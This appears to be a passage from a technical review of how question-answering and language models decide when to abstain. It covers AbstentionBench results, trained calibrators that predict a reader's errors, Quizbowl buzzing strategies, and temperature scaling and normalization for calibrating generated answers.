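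- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

In a typical case of missing context, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. SQuAD 2.0 is included as a case of missing context, but SelfAware is not included because its questions aren't labeled by situation.

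A model can abstain in this benchmark by saying that it does not know, asking for the missing detail, or pointing out the false premise. A second language model judges whether a response counts as abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, which measures how often the model abstained when a question called for it.

Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1's average recall was 0.66 with 8 billion parameters and 0.68 with 405 billion. More surprisingly, recall fell sharply after training for reasoning, which teaches a model to write out a long chain of steps before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

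| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The loss averages 24 percentage points and also occurred in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. On a set of mathematics problems with missing information, letting s1.1 reason at greater length improved its accuracy but made it abstain less. The models' intermediate steps often contained expressions of doubt, but the models still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it cannot.

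Two pairs of models are a small sample, and OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 0.66, about the same as the ordinary models. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. This would fit the scoring rule for abstention, since a model that isn't penalized for wrong answers should always guess. But their most direct evidence is weak. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of their model after each training stage, and the stage with such rewards lowered average recall only from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small version and from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large one.

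Recall also doesn't measure needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because they found that models rarely abstained on answerable questions. In Inspect Evals' separate implementation of *AbstentionBench*, however, Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same recall on a subset of the questions as in the original study, but a precision of only 0.54, so nearly half of its abstentions were on questions that had answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the refusal rate on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, on which a model that refused everything would score 100%.

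As *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) observes, AbstentionBench sorts questions into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. It has no class for questions that have an answer but that the model being tested would get wrong. The closest it comes is FreshQA, a dataset about changing facts, where the right response depends on when the model's training data ends. The standard version marks a question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024. A model with newer training data may know the current answer and would lose credit for giving it.

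### Newer models

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) gave the finding about reasoning broader support by comparing reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench and the rest from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions showed the opposite pattern. This difference came mainly from four of the six pairs.

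The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but they kept reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with a reward that penalized reasoning beyond that point. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. The damage to abstention therefore seems to come at least partly from what developers reward, and not from reasoning as such.

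*TIAR* (2026) tests two larger commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six of the AbstentionBench datasets. Both were much better at recognizing questions whose answers nobody knows than at noticing missing information in mathematics problems. On the questions nobody can answer, GPT-5.2 abstained 96% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. On the mathematics problems with missing information, they abstained only 68% and 62% of the time, though neither abstained on a problem that had an answer. The samples were probably small, since 68% and 62% match 36 and 33 problems out of 53.

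*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question has two versions, one that includes the right answer and one that replaces it with a wrong one. Both also offer the option "I abstain from answering". A model that knows the finding should choose the right answer when it is there and abstain when it is not. Kadavath and colleagues had problems with a similar "none of the above" option in 2022.

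When the right answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically significant for just two, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

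This test measures whether a model detects that every option is wrong, although the question has a known answer. Wilcox and colleagues count any abstention as false if the right answer was among the options. But under selective prediction, a model that has never encountered an obscure finding about the Arctic should abstain even when the right answer is listed. Astra abstained most often and had the highest share of correct answers among those it gave. That could mean that it withheld answers it would have got wrong, or only that it had more relevant knowledge than the other models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how often it would have been right on the questions it declined.

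## Training a second model to predict the reader's errors

A reader model's probability for its top answer, called MaxProb, helps to predict whether that answer is wrong. The probabilities of its other candidates, the length of the passage and the wording of the question may also help. To use this evidence, a developer has the reader answer questions it did not see in training and marks each answer right or wrong. The developer then trains a second model, the calibrator, to predict these marks, and uses the calibrator's estimate instead of MaxProb as the confidence score. The questions must be new to the reader because it does better on the ones it trained on, so a calibrator trained on those would predict too few errors.

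### Error predictors for semantic parsing and Quizbowl

A semantic parser translates a sentence into a formal command that a computer can execute. In *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Dong, Quirk and Lapata (2018) worked with parsers that turned requests such as "email me if the window opens" into small automation programs, and English descriptions into lines of Python. Such a parser always outputs something, even if it is only a random guess.

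Dong and colleagues identified three causes of uncertainty and measured each. First, training may have left the parser's parameters poorly determined. To detect this, they ran the parser 30 times on the same sentence, each time switching off randomly chosen parts of the network (a technique called dropout), and treated large swings in the output's probability as a sign of uncertainty. Second, the sentence may differ from the training data, so they counted its unknown words and estimated how probable its wording was. Third, the sentence may be ambiguous. "The flight is at 9 o'clock" can mean morning or evening, and the parser may then give two translations similar probabilities.

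Their calibrator combined these measures using boosted decision trees, a series of small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. They tested it by rank correlation, which is 1 if confidence and output quality rank the sentences in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For the automation programs, the correlation was 0.48 with the parser's own probability and 0.63 with the calibrator. For Python, it rose from 0.69 to 0.79. The measures of unfamiliar input contributed least, probably because most of the test sentences resembled the training data.

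In the trivia game Quizbowl, players must also decide when to answer. A moderator reads a question aloud, with clues that go from obscure to easy, and a player can interrupt at any word. A right answer earns 10 points, while a wrong one loses 5 and bars the player from trying again. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) divided the task between two models. A guesser ranks the possible answers after each word, and a buzzer decides whether to give the top guess or wait.

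The simplest buzzer interrupted when the guesser's top probability passed a threshold. This was much too early, because that probability was often higher than the guesser's real chance of being right. The trained buzzers used the guesser's ten highest scores, the gaps between them, and how the scores had changed since the previous word. A top guess that keeps changing suggests an error even if its score is high. On one question about the clarinet, the threshold buzzer interrupted with "bassoon". A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier words, waited until the guesser switched to "clarinet" and still answered well before the first human to answer correctly.

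Rodriguez and colleagues estimated each buzzer's chance of beating an average human player on a question. The chance was about 1% for the threshold buzzer, 30% for the recurrent network, and 50% for a perfect buzzer with the same guesser.

In Quizbowl, the penalty for a wrong answer is half the reward for a right one, so a player who ignored opponents and later clues should buzz whenever the chance of being right is above one third. But later clues are easier, which is a reason to wait for higher confidence. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes a Quizbowl system that computes the same expected value but buzzes only if the model states a confidence of at least 90%, a threshold meant as a safety margin.

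### A test with unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues studied whether a calibrator still helps when half of the questions come from a domain that the developer did not foresee. Their reader was BERT-base, a pretrained language model that they used in a version trained on SQuAD 1.1. For each test they mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other datasets:

- NewsQA, which uses news articles;
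- TriviaQA and SearchQA, which pair trivia questions with web snippets;
- HotpotQA, whose questions are supposed to require combining several facts;
- Natural Questions, which consists of queries that people typed into a search engine.

The developer in this setup has no examples from the unfamiliar half of the test, but does have 2,000 questions from a third dataset, which represent unfamiliar questions that a developer could anticipate. Kamath and colleagues averaged their results over all 20 ways to choose one of five datasets as the unknown domain and another as the known one.

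The calibrator was a random forest, which trains each of its decision trees on a random part of the data and combines their outputs into a probability. It used only seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the reader's answer, and the reader's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from the known domain, and tuned its settings on another 400 from each.

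They compared this calibrator with one trained on 4,000 questions from SQuAD alone, so that both had the same amount of data. They also tried adding the 2,000 known-domain questions to the reader's own training data and using MaxProb. The table shows the results.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with known-domain questions added to reader training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
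| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Best possible with the original reader | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from the reader's accuracy. The reader gets about 81% of the SQuAD questions right and on average 39% of the others, or roughly 60 out of every 100 in the mixture. A perfect confidence score would rank those 60 first, so the system could add 15 wrong answers before its accuracy fell to 80%.

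The full calibrator gains 7.8 points over MaxProb, a little under a third of the distance to the best possible result. Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone gains 5.4 points, so most of the improvement requires no out-of-domain data. Adding questions from the known domain contributes the other 2.4 points. The benefit is modest, but the calibrator is a random forest on seven features and takes much less time to train than a reader.

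Training the reader on the same questions helped less because what it learned generally did not carry over to other domains. For example, 2,000 SearchQA questions raised its accuracy on SearchQA from 18% to 60% but left its accuracy on HotpotQA and NewsQA almost unchanged. If the developer can obtain questions from the test domain, however, the retrained reader with MaxProb does better than the calibrator, with an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.35% compared with 17.87%. Retraining the reader is therefore the better choice when the developer knows what users will ask, and the calibrator is most useful for unexpected questions.

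### Dropout and its cost

Like Dong and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues also ran the reader with dropout, switching off a new random selection of units in each of 30 runs. Averaging the answer's probability over the 30 runs gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, better than the ordinary calibrator and without a second model. A calibrator that used these averaged probabilities reached 60.0%, the best result in the study.

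But at this accuracy, dropout removes most of the calibrator's advantage over retraining. A reader also trained on the known-domain questions, with its probabilities averaged over 30 dropout runs, covered 59.6% of questions. The calibrator keeps a clear lead only at 90% accuracy, where it covers 35.0% of questions and the retrained reader covers 30.4%.

This method takes 30 times as much computation per answer and requires access to the inside of the network, which developers who use someone else's model over the internet usually lack. Kamath and colleagues therefore did the rest of their analysis without dropout.

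Using the variance of the probabilities over the 30 runs, instead of their average, gave only 24.5% coverage, probably because variance is low whether the probabilities are consistently high or consistently low. If a reader assigns its top answer about 5% in every run, the variance is close to zero, so the system treats the answer as very reliable.

### Why one threshold cannot serve a mixture

When the reader assigned its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions, but only about 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A developer who wants to show only answers with at least a 70% chance of being right should accept the SQuAD answers at 0.6 and reject those to unfamiliar questions, but a threshold on MaxProb must accept or reject both.

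MaxProb was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but not low enough. The calibrator uses more information, and the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar questions at the same confidence was smaller.

The calibrator's gain came almost entirely from familiar questions, those from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy, the system answered about 30 SQuAD questions and 18 unfamiliar ones out of every 100 in the mixture when it used MaxProb, and about 38 and 18 when it used the calibrator. These rough counts come from multiplying coverage by the share of answers that Kamath and colleagues report for each half of the test. The calibrator discounted unfamiliar questions more appropriately, so it could accept more SQuAD questions at the same overall risk.

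Detecting unfamiliar questions works less well than predicting errors. Kamath and colleagues trained a random forest on the same features and data to predict whether a question came from SQuAD, and used its output as the confidence score. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 37.9%, well below MaxProb. Even a perfect detector would do worse than either calibrator if it had no other information about which answers were right. It would accept the whole SQuAD half, at 81% accuracy, but could then add only about one unfamiliar question per hundred test questions before accuracy fell below 80%, giving coverage of about 51%.

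If the mixture is the problem, the calibrator should lose its advantage when all the questions are of one kind. Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions in the test from none to all and changed the calibrator's training data to match. The calibrator's advantage over MaxProb was close to zero when the test had only one kind of question and much larger when it had a mixture. On a test of only unfamiliar questions, MaxProb is still overconfident, but it can rank right answers above wrong ones about as well as the calibrator does.

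Part of the gap between 80% and 45% comes from how SQuAD grades answers. Each training question has one correct answer, but test questions can have several. A reader that learns to match one answer will therefore be right more often than its probabilities suggest. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per test question, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions, which left a smaller gap.

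### What the calibrator relies on, and where it fails

Kamath and colleagues tested the calibrator with different features removed. Without the reader's top five probabilities, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 24.6%, so the calibrator mostly refines the reader's own confidence. Removing only the top probability reduced coverage only slightly, to 55.5%, perhaps because the other four contain much of the same information. Removing those four instead reduced it to 54.3%.

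Passage length was the most important feature apart from the probabilities. Without it, coverage was 51.7%, almost the same as the 51.8% from adding the known-domain questions to the reader's training. At this accuracy, the calibrator's advantage over retraining therefore depends on having passage length as a feature.

Passage length could help the calibrator for two reasons. A longer passage contains more candidate spans, so the same probability from the reader may correspond to a different chance that the answer is correct. Passage length also differs greatly between datasets, so the calibrator may partly be using it to recognize which dataset a question came from. Length would be less reliable for this second purpose in a product whose users submit passages of every length from many sources.

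The choice of known domain also mattered. Training the calibrator on TriviaQA helped most with SearchQA, and vice versa, as both use web snippets. Training on NewsQA helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because none of the others focuses on questions that combine facts. The calibrator still did better than MaxProb for every pair of datasets, but a developer cannot expect one collection of unfamiliar questions to represent all others equally well.

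Kamath and colleagues looked at what kinds of error remained by examining cases in which the system was confident but its answer was marked wrong, and cases in which it abstained although the reader was right. They used NewsQA as the known domain and drew 100 cases of each kind from the 1,000 most extreme.

With TriviaQA as the unknown domain, 62% of the reader's apparently overconfident errors were not really errors, but valid alternative answers or spans slightly different from the official one. With HotpotQA, the figure was 34%. Exact match had counted all of these answers as wrong, so the systems' measured risk was probably too high. The calibrator's training labels came from the same grading, so it also learned to predict "errors" that a human would accept.

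On TriviaQA, 45% of the system's needless abstentions came from long chains of references, where the reader had to connect an expression with something mentioned much earlier, sometimes in the article's title. Other passages used wording that is rare in SQuAD and NewsQA, such as "said bye bye" for "banned". On HotpotQA, 65% of the needless abstentions involved a passage with only one plausible answer. The reader may have got these questions right without combining facts, so its low confidence was arguably reasonable.

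### Does a calibrator beat MaxProb in general?

Two years later, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) reached a more negative conclusion in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. No method they tested consistently and considerably outperformed MaxProb across all three settings, which were data similar to the training data, out-of-domain data, and adversarial data written to mislead models. Their 17 datasets covered question answering, detecting duplicate questions or sentences, and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

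Their question-answering results, with BERT-base readers trained on SQuAD, are less negative than this conclusion might suggest. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better.

| Confidence score | SQuAD | Other domains | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 30 runs | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
| Calibrator with features like those of Kamath and colleagues | 6.15 | 45.93 | 33.27 |
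| Calibrator that reads the whole input text | 14.72 | 60.31 | 47.87 |

The feature-based calibrator has a small advantage in every column. Varshney and colleagues write that all the methods did worse than MaxProb on adversarial data. Their own question-answering results contradict this, though the feature-based calibrator did do worse than MaxProb on adversarial data for the other two tasks.

The calibrator's clearest success was on a dataset of inferences about dialogue, where it reduced the area from 7.36 to 3.88. The classifier was right 94% of the time when it predicted that one sentence followed from the other, but only 76% of the time when it predicted "neutral". Since the calibrator could use the predicted label as a feature, it learned to score neutral predictions lower. In extractive question answering, the reader selects spans instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so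 this benefit does not transfer.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested calibrators under different conditions. Varshney and colleagues scored familiar, out-of-domain and adversarial data separately. Kamath and colleagues found their large gain on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, and they too found almost no advantage over MaxProb on questions of one kind. Varshney and colleagues also trained all their calibrators on familiar data only, so they did not test training on questions from a known second domain.

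Together, the results suggest that a calibrator is worth adding when a system receives different kinds of questions and its accuracy at a given confidence varies between them. If all its questions are alike, MaxProb does about as well and needs no extra data. The evidence that a calibrator helps with mixed questions is still narrow, because every mixture in the main experiments of Kamath and colleagues combined SQuAD with one other dataset in equal parts, while a public search engine receives many kinds of questions in changing proportions.

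### Calibrators that use the question and passage

The seven features contain almost nothing about what the question asks. Kamath and colleagues tried adding the question's length and the number of words it shares with the passage, but neither helped. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, gave the calibrator a much fuller description of the question and passage. The reader's last layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Zhang and colleagues averaged these lists into one list of 768 numbers and trained boosted decision trees to predict errors from it.

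They suggest that this helps the calibrator identify questions about rare people or things, and passages that share few words with the question. They also reworded each passage by translating it into French or German and back into English, and added the averaged numbers for the new version.

The next table shows coverage at 80% accuracy for a reader trained on SQuAD. Zhang and colleagues trained the calibrators on SQuAD and Natural Questions. The first column shows results on new questions from those two datasets, and the second shows results on four datasets that neither the reader nor the calibrators had seen.

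| Confidence score | Same datasets | Four unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 49.2% | 45.9% |
| Calibrator with features from Kamath and colleagues, including dropout | 53.4% | 51.5% |
| The reader's averaged numbers only | 57.8% | 54.3% |
| Both sets of features | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Both, plus the reworded passage | 60.7% | 57.6% |

The full method also did best when HotpotQA replaced Natural Questions in the calibrator's training, but the gains were smaller. Coverage on the unseen datasets was 38.3% with MaxProb, 39.7% with the earlier features, and 43.9% with the full method.

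Zhang and colleagues' calibrator used numbers from the reader's last layer, from which the reader also computes its span scores. It therefore had information about how the reader had processed the question as well as about the question. The calibrator that read the whole text in Varshney and colleagues' experiments was a separate BERT model, which had to learn from the text alone where another model would fail. This difference may explain its poor results, and it suggests that a calibrator needs evidence about the particular model whose errors it predicts.

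Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to questions that came without a passage. One system searched Wikipedia and selected a span, while another, the language model T5, wrote an answer from the question alone. For T5, the calibrator used the averaged numbers for the question and the probability of the answer. The calibrator predicted errors more accurately for T5, but the system that selected spans could answer more questions at a fixed accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) is a later predictor of this type that also leaves out the answer.

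Another approach predicts errors based on which words the reader's answer depended on. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) identified these words with LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods that alter the input slightly and record how the model's output changes. Words whose alteration changes the output a lot receive high importance scores. According to *CATfOOD* (2023), Ye and Durrett's method then groups the words by linguistic category, such as part of speech, and adds up the scores in each group to form the calibrator's features. A calibrator could then learn, for example, that answers are less reliable when they depend mostly on prepositions.

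This approach needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it suits commercial models whose internals are hidden. *CATfOOD* criticizes it for considering only explanation methods with this property, and for reducing the important words to their categories. The calibrator cannot distinguish two equally important nouns, even if one is the name asked about and the other is irrelevant. *CATfOOD* therefore adds numerical representations of the important words' meanings, and tests explanations that use the model's attention and gradients, which require access to its internals.

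### Moving a calibrator to another dataset

Recent work has applied the same idea to large language models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters, to answer factual questions without a passage. They then trained a selector, which serves as the calibrator, to read a question with a proposed answer and estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The selector is a copy of the same model with a small set of additional trained parameters.

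For training, Qwen3-14B produced four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and a program marked them by exact match. Terven and colleagues used 500 further TriviaQA questions to adjust the selector's scores so they would work as probabilities. They adjusted the comparison system's scores in the same way, but those scores came from the original model's judgement of its own answers, without additional training.

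Both systems showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being right was above 65% in one test and 85% in another. For a threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention earned nothing. A system therefore scores above zero only if fewer than 35% of the answers it shows are wrong at the first threshold, and fewer than 15% at the second.

| Dataset and threshold | Original model: coverage | Original model: risk | Trained selector: coverage | Trained selector: risk |
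|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 85% | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Natural Questions, 65% | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| Natural Questions, 85% | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, average coverage over the two thresholds rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while overall risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Most of the increase in coverage came from the higher threshold, where only two of 2,000 answers had passed using the original model's scores. At the lower threshold, coverage stayed about the same and errors fell.

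The additional labels alone do not explain the improvement. Terven and colleagues gained nothing by using the same 8,000 marked answers to readjust the original model's score. The selector did better because it learned something new about which answers to which questions tend to be right. Like the calibrator that performed badly for Varshney and colleagues, the selector reads only text, but it starts with the same knowledge as the model that produced the answers because it is a copy of that model.

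Terven and colleagues then applied the selector to 500 questions from Natural Questions without adjusting anything. It still ranked answers better than the original model's scores did (AUROC 0.79 versus 0.65), but its probabilities were much too high. A third of the answers it rated above 85% were marked wrong. Its average score was −0.012, better than the original model's −0.031 but worse than the zero it would have earned by never answering.

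A stricter threshold might not solve the problem. On 200 of these questions, the selector's risk stayed between about 35% and 41% as the threshold rose from 60% to 90%, although few answers remained at the highest thresholds.

Some of the answers marked as errors were again acceptable. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses, half from each dataset, and found that exact match had wrongly rejected 40, including 19 from Natural Questions. Correcting these raised the selector's average score on Natural Questions to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006. This is too uncertain to show whether the selector did better or worse than never answering. The review covered only part of the test, and one person checked labels proposed by ChatGPT, so other acceptable answers may still be marked as errors.

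Kamath and colleagues measured coverage at 80% accuracy by using the correct answers to the test questions to find the threshold that gave that accuracy. This is a fair way to compare rankings, but a working system must choose its threshold before anyone knows which answers are right. Terven and colleagues chose theirs in advance, and when they applied their selector to Natural Questions, better ranking was not enough to keep risk within the intended limit. They had trained the selector only on TriviaQA and did not test whether training it on a second domain would have helped.

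## Calibrating language models that generate their answers

A developer can correct the probabilities that the answering model already produces instead of training a second model to predict errors. A simple correction often works for models that choose from a fixed list of labels. The probabilities are harder to correct when a model writes its answer, because the probability of a text depends on its wording and length as well as its meaning.

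### Temperature scaling

In 2005 researchers found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities when they sorted examples into two classes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this no longer held for the much larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, an old 5-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%.

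A likely cause is the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Once a large network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. This makes it overconfident on new images, where it still makes mistakes.

Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, the temperature T. The network divides all its scores by T before applying the softmax:

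confidence = largest value of softmax(scores / T).

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The museum reader's scores of 3, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. With a temperature of 2, they become 63%, 23% and 14%. "1902" is still the top answer, so accuracy does not change.

The developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held out from training. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 parameters overfitted the labelled examples and raised ECE to 25.49%. Guo and colleagues assumed that the labelled examples and the test data came from the same distribution.

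Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, also tested models on unfamiliar data. They used BERT and the similar RoBERTa to choose among a few labels in three language tasks. On new examples from the training datasets, ECE was below 3%, and temperature scaling lowered it to about 1%. On related but unfamiliar datasets, ECE ranged from 3.6% to 12.6% before temperature scaling.

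The highest ECE was BERT's on HellaSWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. Using the temperature chosen on familiar data did not help, leaving ECE at 12.8%. The best temperature was about 1 for the familiar data and 3.6 for HellaSWAG. Label smoothing, which here meant training BERT to assign 90% probability instead of 100% to the right label, reduced its ECE on HellaSWAG to 5.7% but raised it on the familiar data from 2.5% to 10%.

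### The probability of a written answer

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, turned to models that write their answers token by token. For a question X and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the answer is

P(answer | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The probability a model gives an answer is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. None of these can exceed 1, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If a model gives each token 90%, a two-token answer has a probability of 81% and a ten-token answer 35%. The 35% is the chance that the model writes exactly that text, which can be very different from the chance that the answer is right.

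To get a usable confidence score, Jiang and colleagues compared each answer with a set of candidates:

normalized probability = P(answer | X) / sum of P(candidate | X) over all candidates.

If four options have raw probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the first has a normalized probability of 60%. It would still be 60% if all four raw values were a hundred times smaller. Normalization therefore corrects for the lower raw probabilities that result when all the options are long, but a long option among short ones remains at a disadvantage.

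For multiple-choice questions, the candidate answers are the options. For extractive questions, scoring every span would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues took the ten most probable first tokens that occurred in the passage, scored the spans that began with them, and kept the five that scored highest as the candidates. These five may not include the right answer.

Their main model was UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on many question-answering datasets in a common text format. Most of the experiments used the version with 3 billion parameters. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, one of their models gave "respiration" a normalized probability of 1.00 and the right answer, "photosynthesis", a probability of 0.00.

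UnifiedQA answered 76.9% of questions correctly on a group of multiple-choice test sets and had an ECE of 0.095. On a harder set by Hendrycks and colleagues, now known as MMLU, its accuracy was 43.7% and its ECE was 0.222. Most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Kadavath and colleagues later found good calibration on multiple-choice questions, partly because their models answered with an option's letter, which removes the effects of an answer's wording and length on its probability.

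These ECE values make the miscalibration look milder than it is, because Jiang and colleagues binned every candidate, including the ones the model rejected. Suppose a model assigns 100% to one of four options and 0% to the rest, and is right on 43.7% of questions. Its chosen options are 56.3 points overconfident. The right answer is among the three rejected options on 56.3% of questions, so 18.8% of rejected options are right. The ECE is then 1/4 × 0.563 + 3/4 × 0.188, or about 0.28. UnifiedQA's ECE of 0.222 on MMLU is not far below that of this completely certain model.

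### Training on the candidates

Ordinary training raises the probability of the right text relative to all other possible texts. Jiang and colleagues continued training UnifiedQA with two objectives that compare only the candidates. One applies the softmax to the candidates' log probabilities. Since e raised to the power of log P is simply P, the result is the normalized probability, and the loss is

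−log(normalized probability of the right answer).

The other objective uses a margin m:

loss = sum over wrong candidates of max(0, m + log P(wrong) − log P(right)).

A wrong candidate adds nothing to the margin loss once the right answer's log probability is at least m higher, whereas the softmax loss keeps falling as the right answer's share approaches 100%. This may be why margin training gave slightly better calibration on the multiple-choice sets. Both objectives left accuracy almost unchanged.

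### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Jiang and colleagues also tried four methods that do not change the model's parameters. One was temperature scaling of the candidates' log probabilities, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and normalizes again. Another used boosted decision trees to estimate the chance that a candidate was right, based on the candidate's normalized probability, how evenly the model spread probability over the candidates, how improbable the input's wording was under the model, and the lengths of the input and output.

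The third method addressed wording. One question describes how Addison practiced for months before a driving test and asks what Addison is like. The right option is "devoted", to which the model gave a probability of 0.04, but it gave "dedicated" 0.94, "dedication" 0.39 and "commitment" 0.11. (These add up to more than 1, so they cannot be the raw probabilities of four different outputs for one input. Jiang and colleagues may have normalized each wording separately against the other options.)

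To reduce this dependence on wording, Jiang and colleagues translated each option into German and back into English, with ten translations in each direction. They kept the five most frequent distinct results, added up their probabilities, and normalized the totals. The method helped mostly with short questions, and using more than ten paraphrases added little benefit.

The last method used a search program to find the most relevant Wikipedia article and gave the model the article's first three sentences along with the question.

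The table gives ECE for each method. The methods in the last five rows start from the margin-trained model for the multiple-choice sets and MMLU, and from the original UnifiedQA for the extractive sets.

| Method | Multiple-choice sets | MMLU | Extractive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, 3 billion parameters | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| Softmax training | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.110 |
| Margin training | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
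| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.055 | 0.088 | 0.103 |
| Paraphrases | 0.051 | 0.122 | 0.114 |
| Retrieved text | 0.051 | 0.130 | 0.110 |
| Temperature, paraphrases and retrieved text | 0.044 | 0.079 | 0.104 |

On the multiple-choice sets, the full combination cut ECE from 0.095 to 0.044. Most of the reduction came from margin training, and most of the rest came from temperature scaling. Paraphrases and retrieved text lowered ECE by only another 0.005, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.8%, apparently because of the retrieved text. On MMLU, margin training and temperature scaling alone did slightly better than the full combination. A developer could therefore get nearly all of the benefit without paraphrasing or retrieval.

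No method improved calibration much on the extractive sets. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the automatically chosen spans in these sets are harder to calibrate than human-written options. UnifiedQA spread its probability much more evenly over the spans than over the options.

They learned the temperature on different datasets from the ones in the test, and the learned value of 1.35 was too high. The best value for the multiple-choice test sets was 1.13. If two candidates have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.13 lowers the higher probability to about 87%, and 1.35 lowers it to about 84%. The combined method therefore made the model underconfident in its more probable candidates. At 1.13, the model's calibration was almost perfect, but finding that value required the answers to the test questions.

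Larger models were better calibrated. With 11 billion parameters, UnifiedQA had an ECE of 0.067 on the multiple-choice sets and 0.175 on MMLU before any correction. A model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer overconfident ones, but higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement. On MMLU, the small model's ECE was 79% of what a completely certain model with the same accuracy would have, and the large model's was 67%.

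Guo and colleagues had found the opposite trend in image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that those networks were large for their training data, whereas language models train on so much text that extra capacity helps them model it.

### When a low ECE is no help

A model could get a perfect score of 0 on Jiang and colleagues' version of ECE without favoring any answer. It could assign 25% to every option of every four-option question, since exactly a quarter of the options are right.

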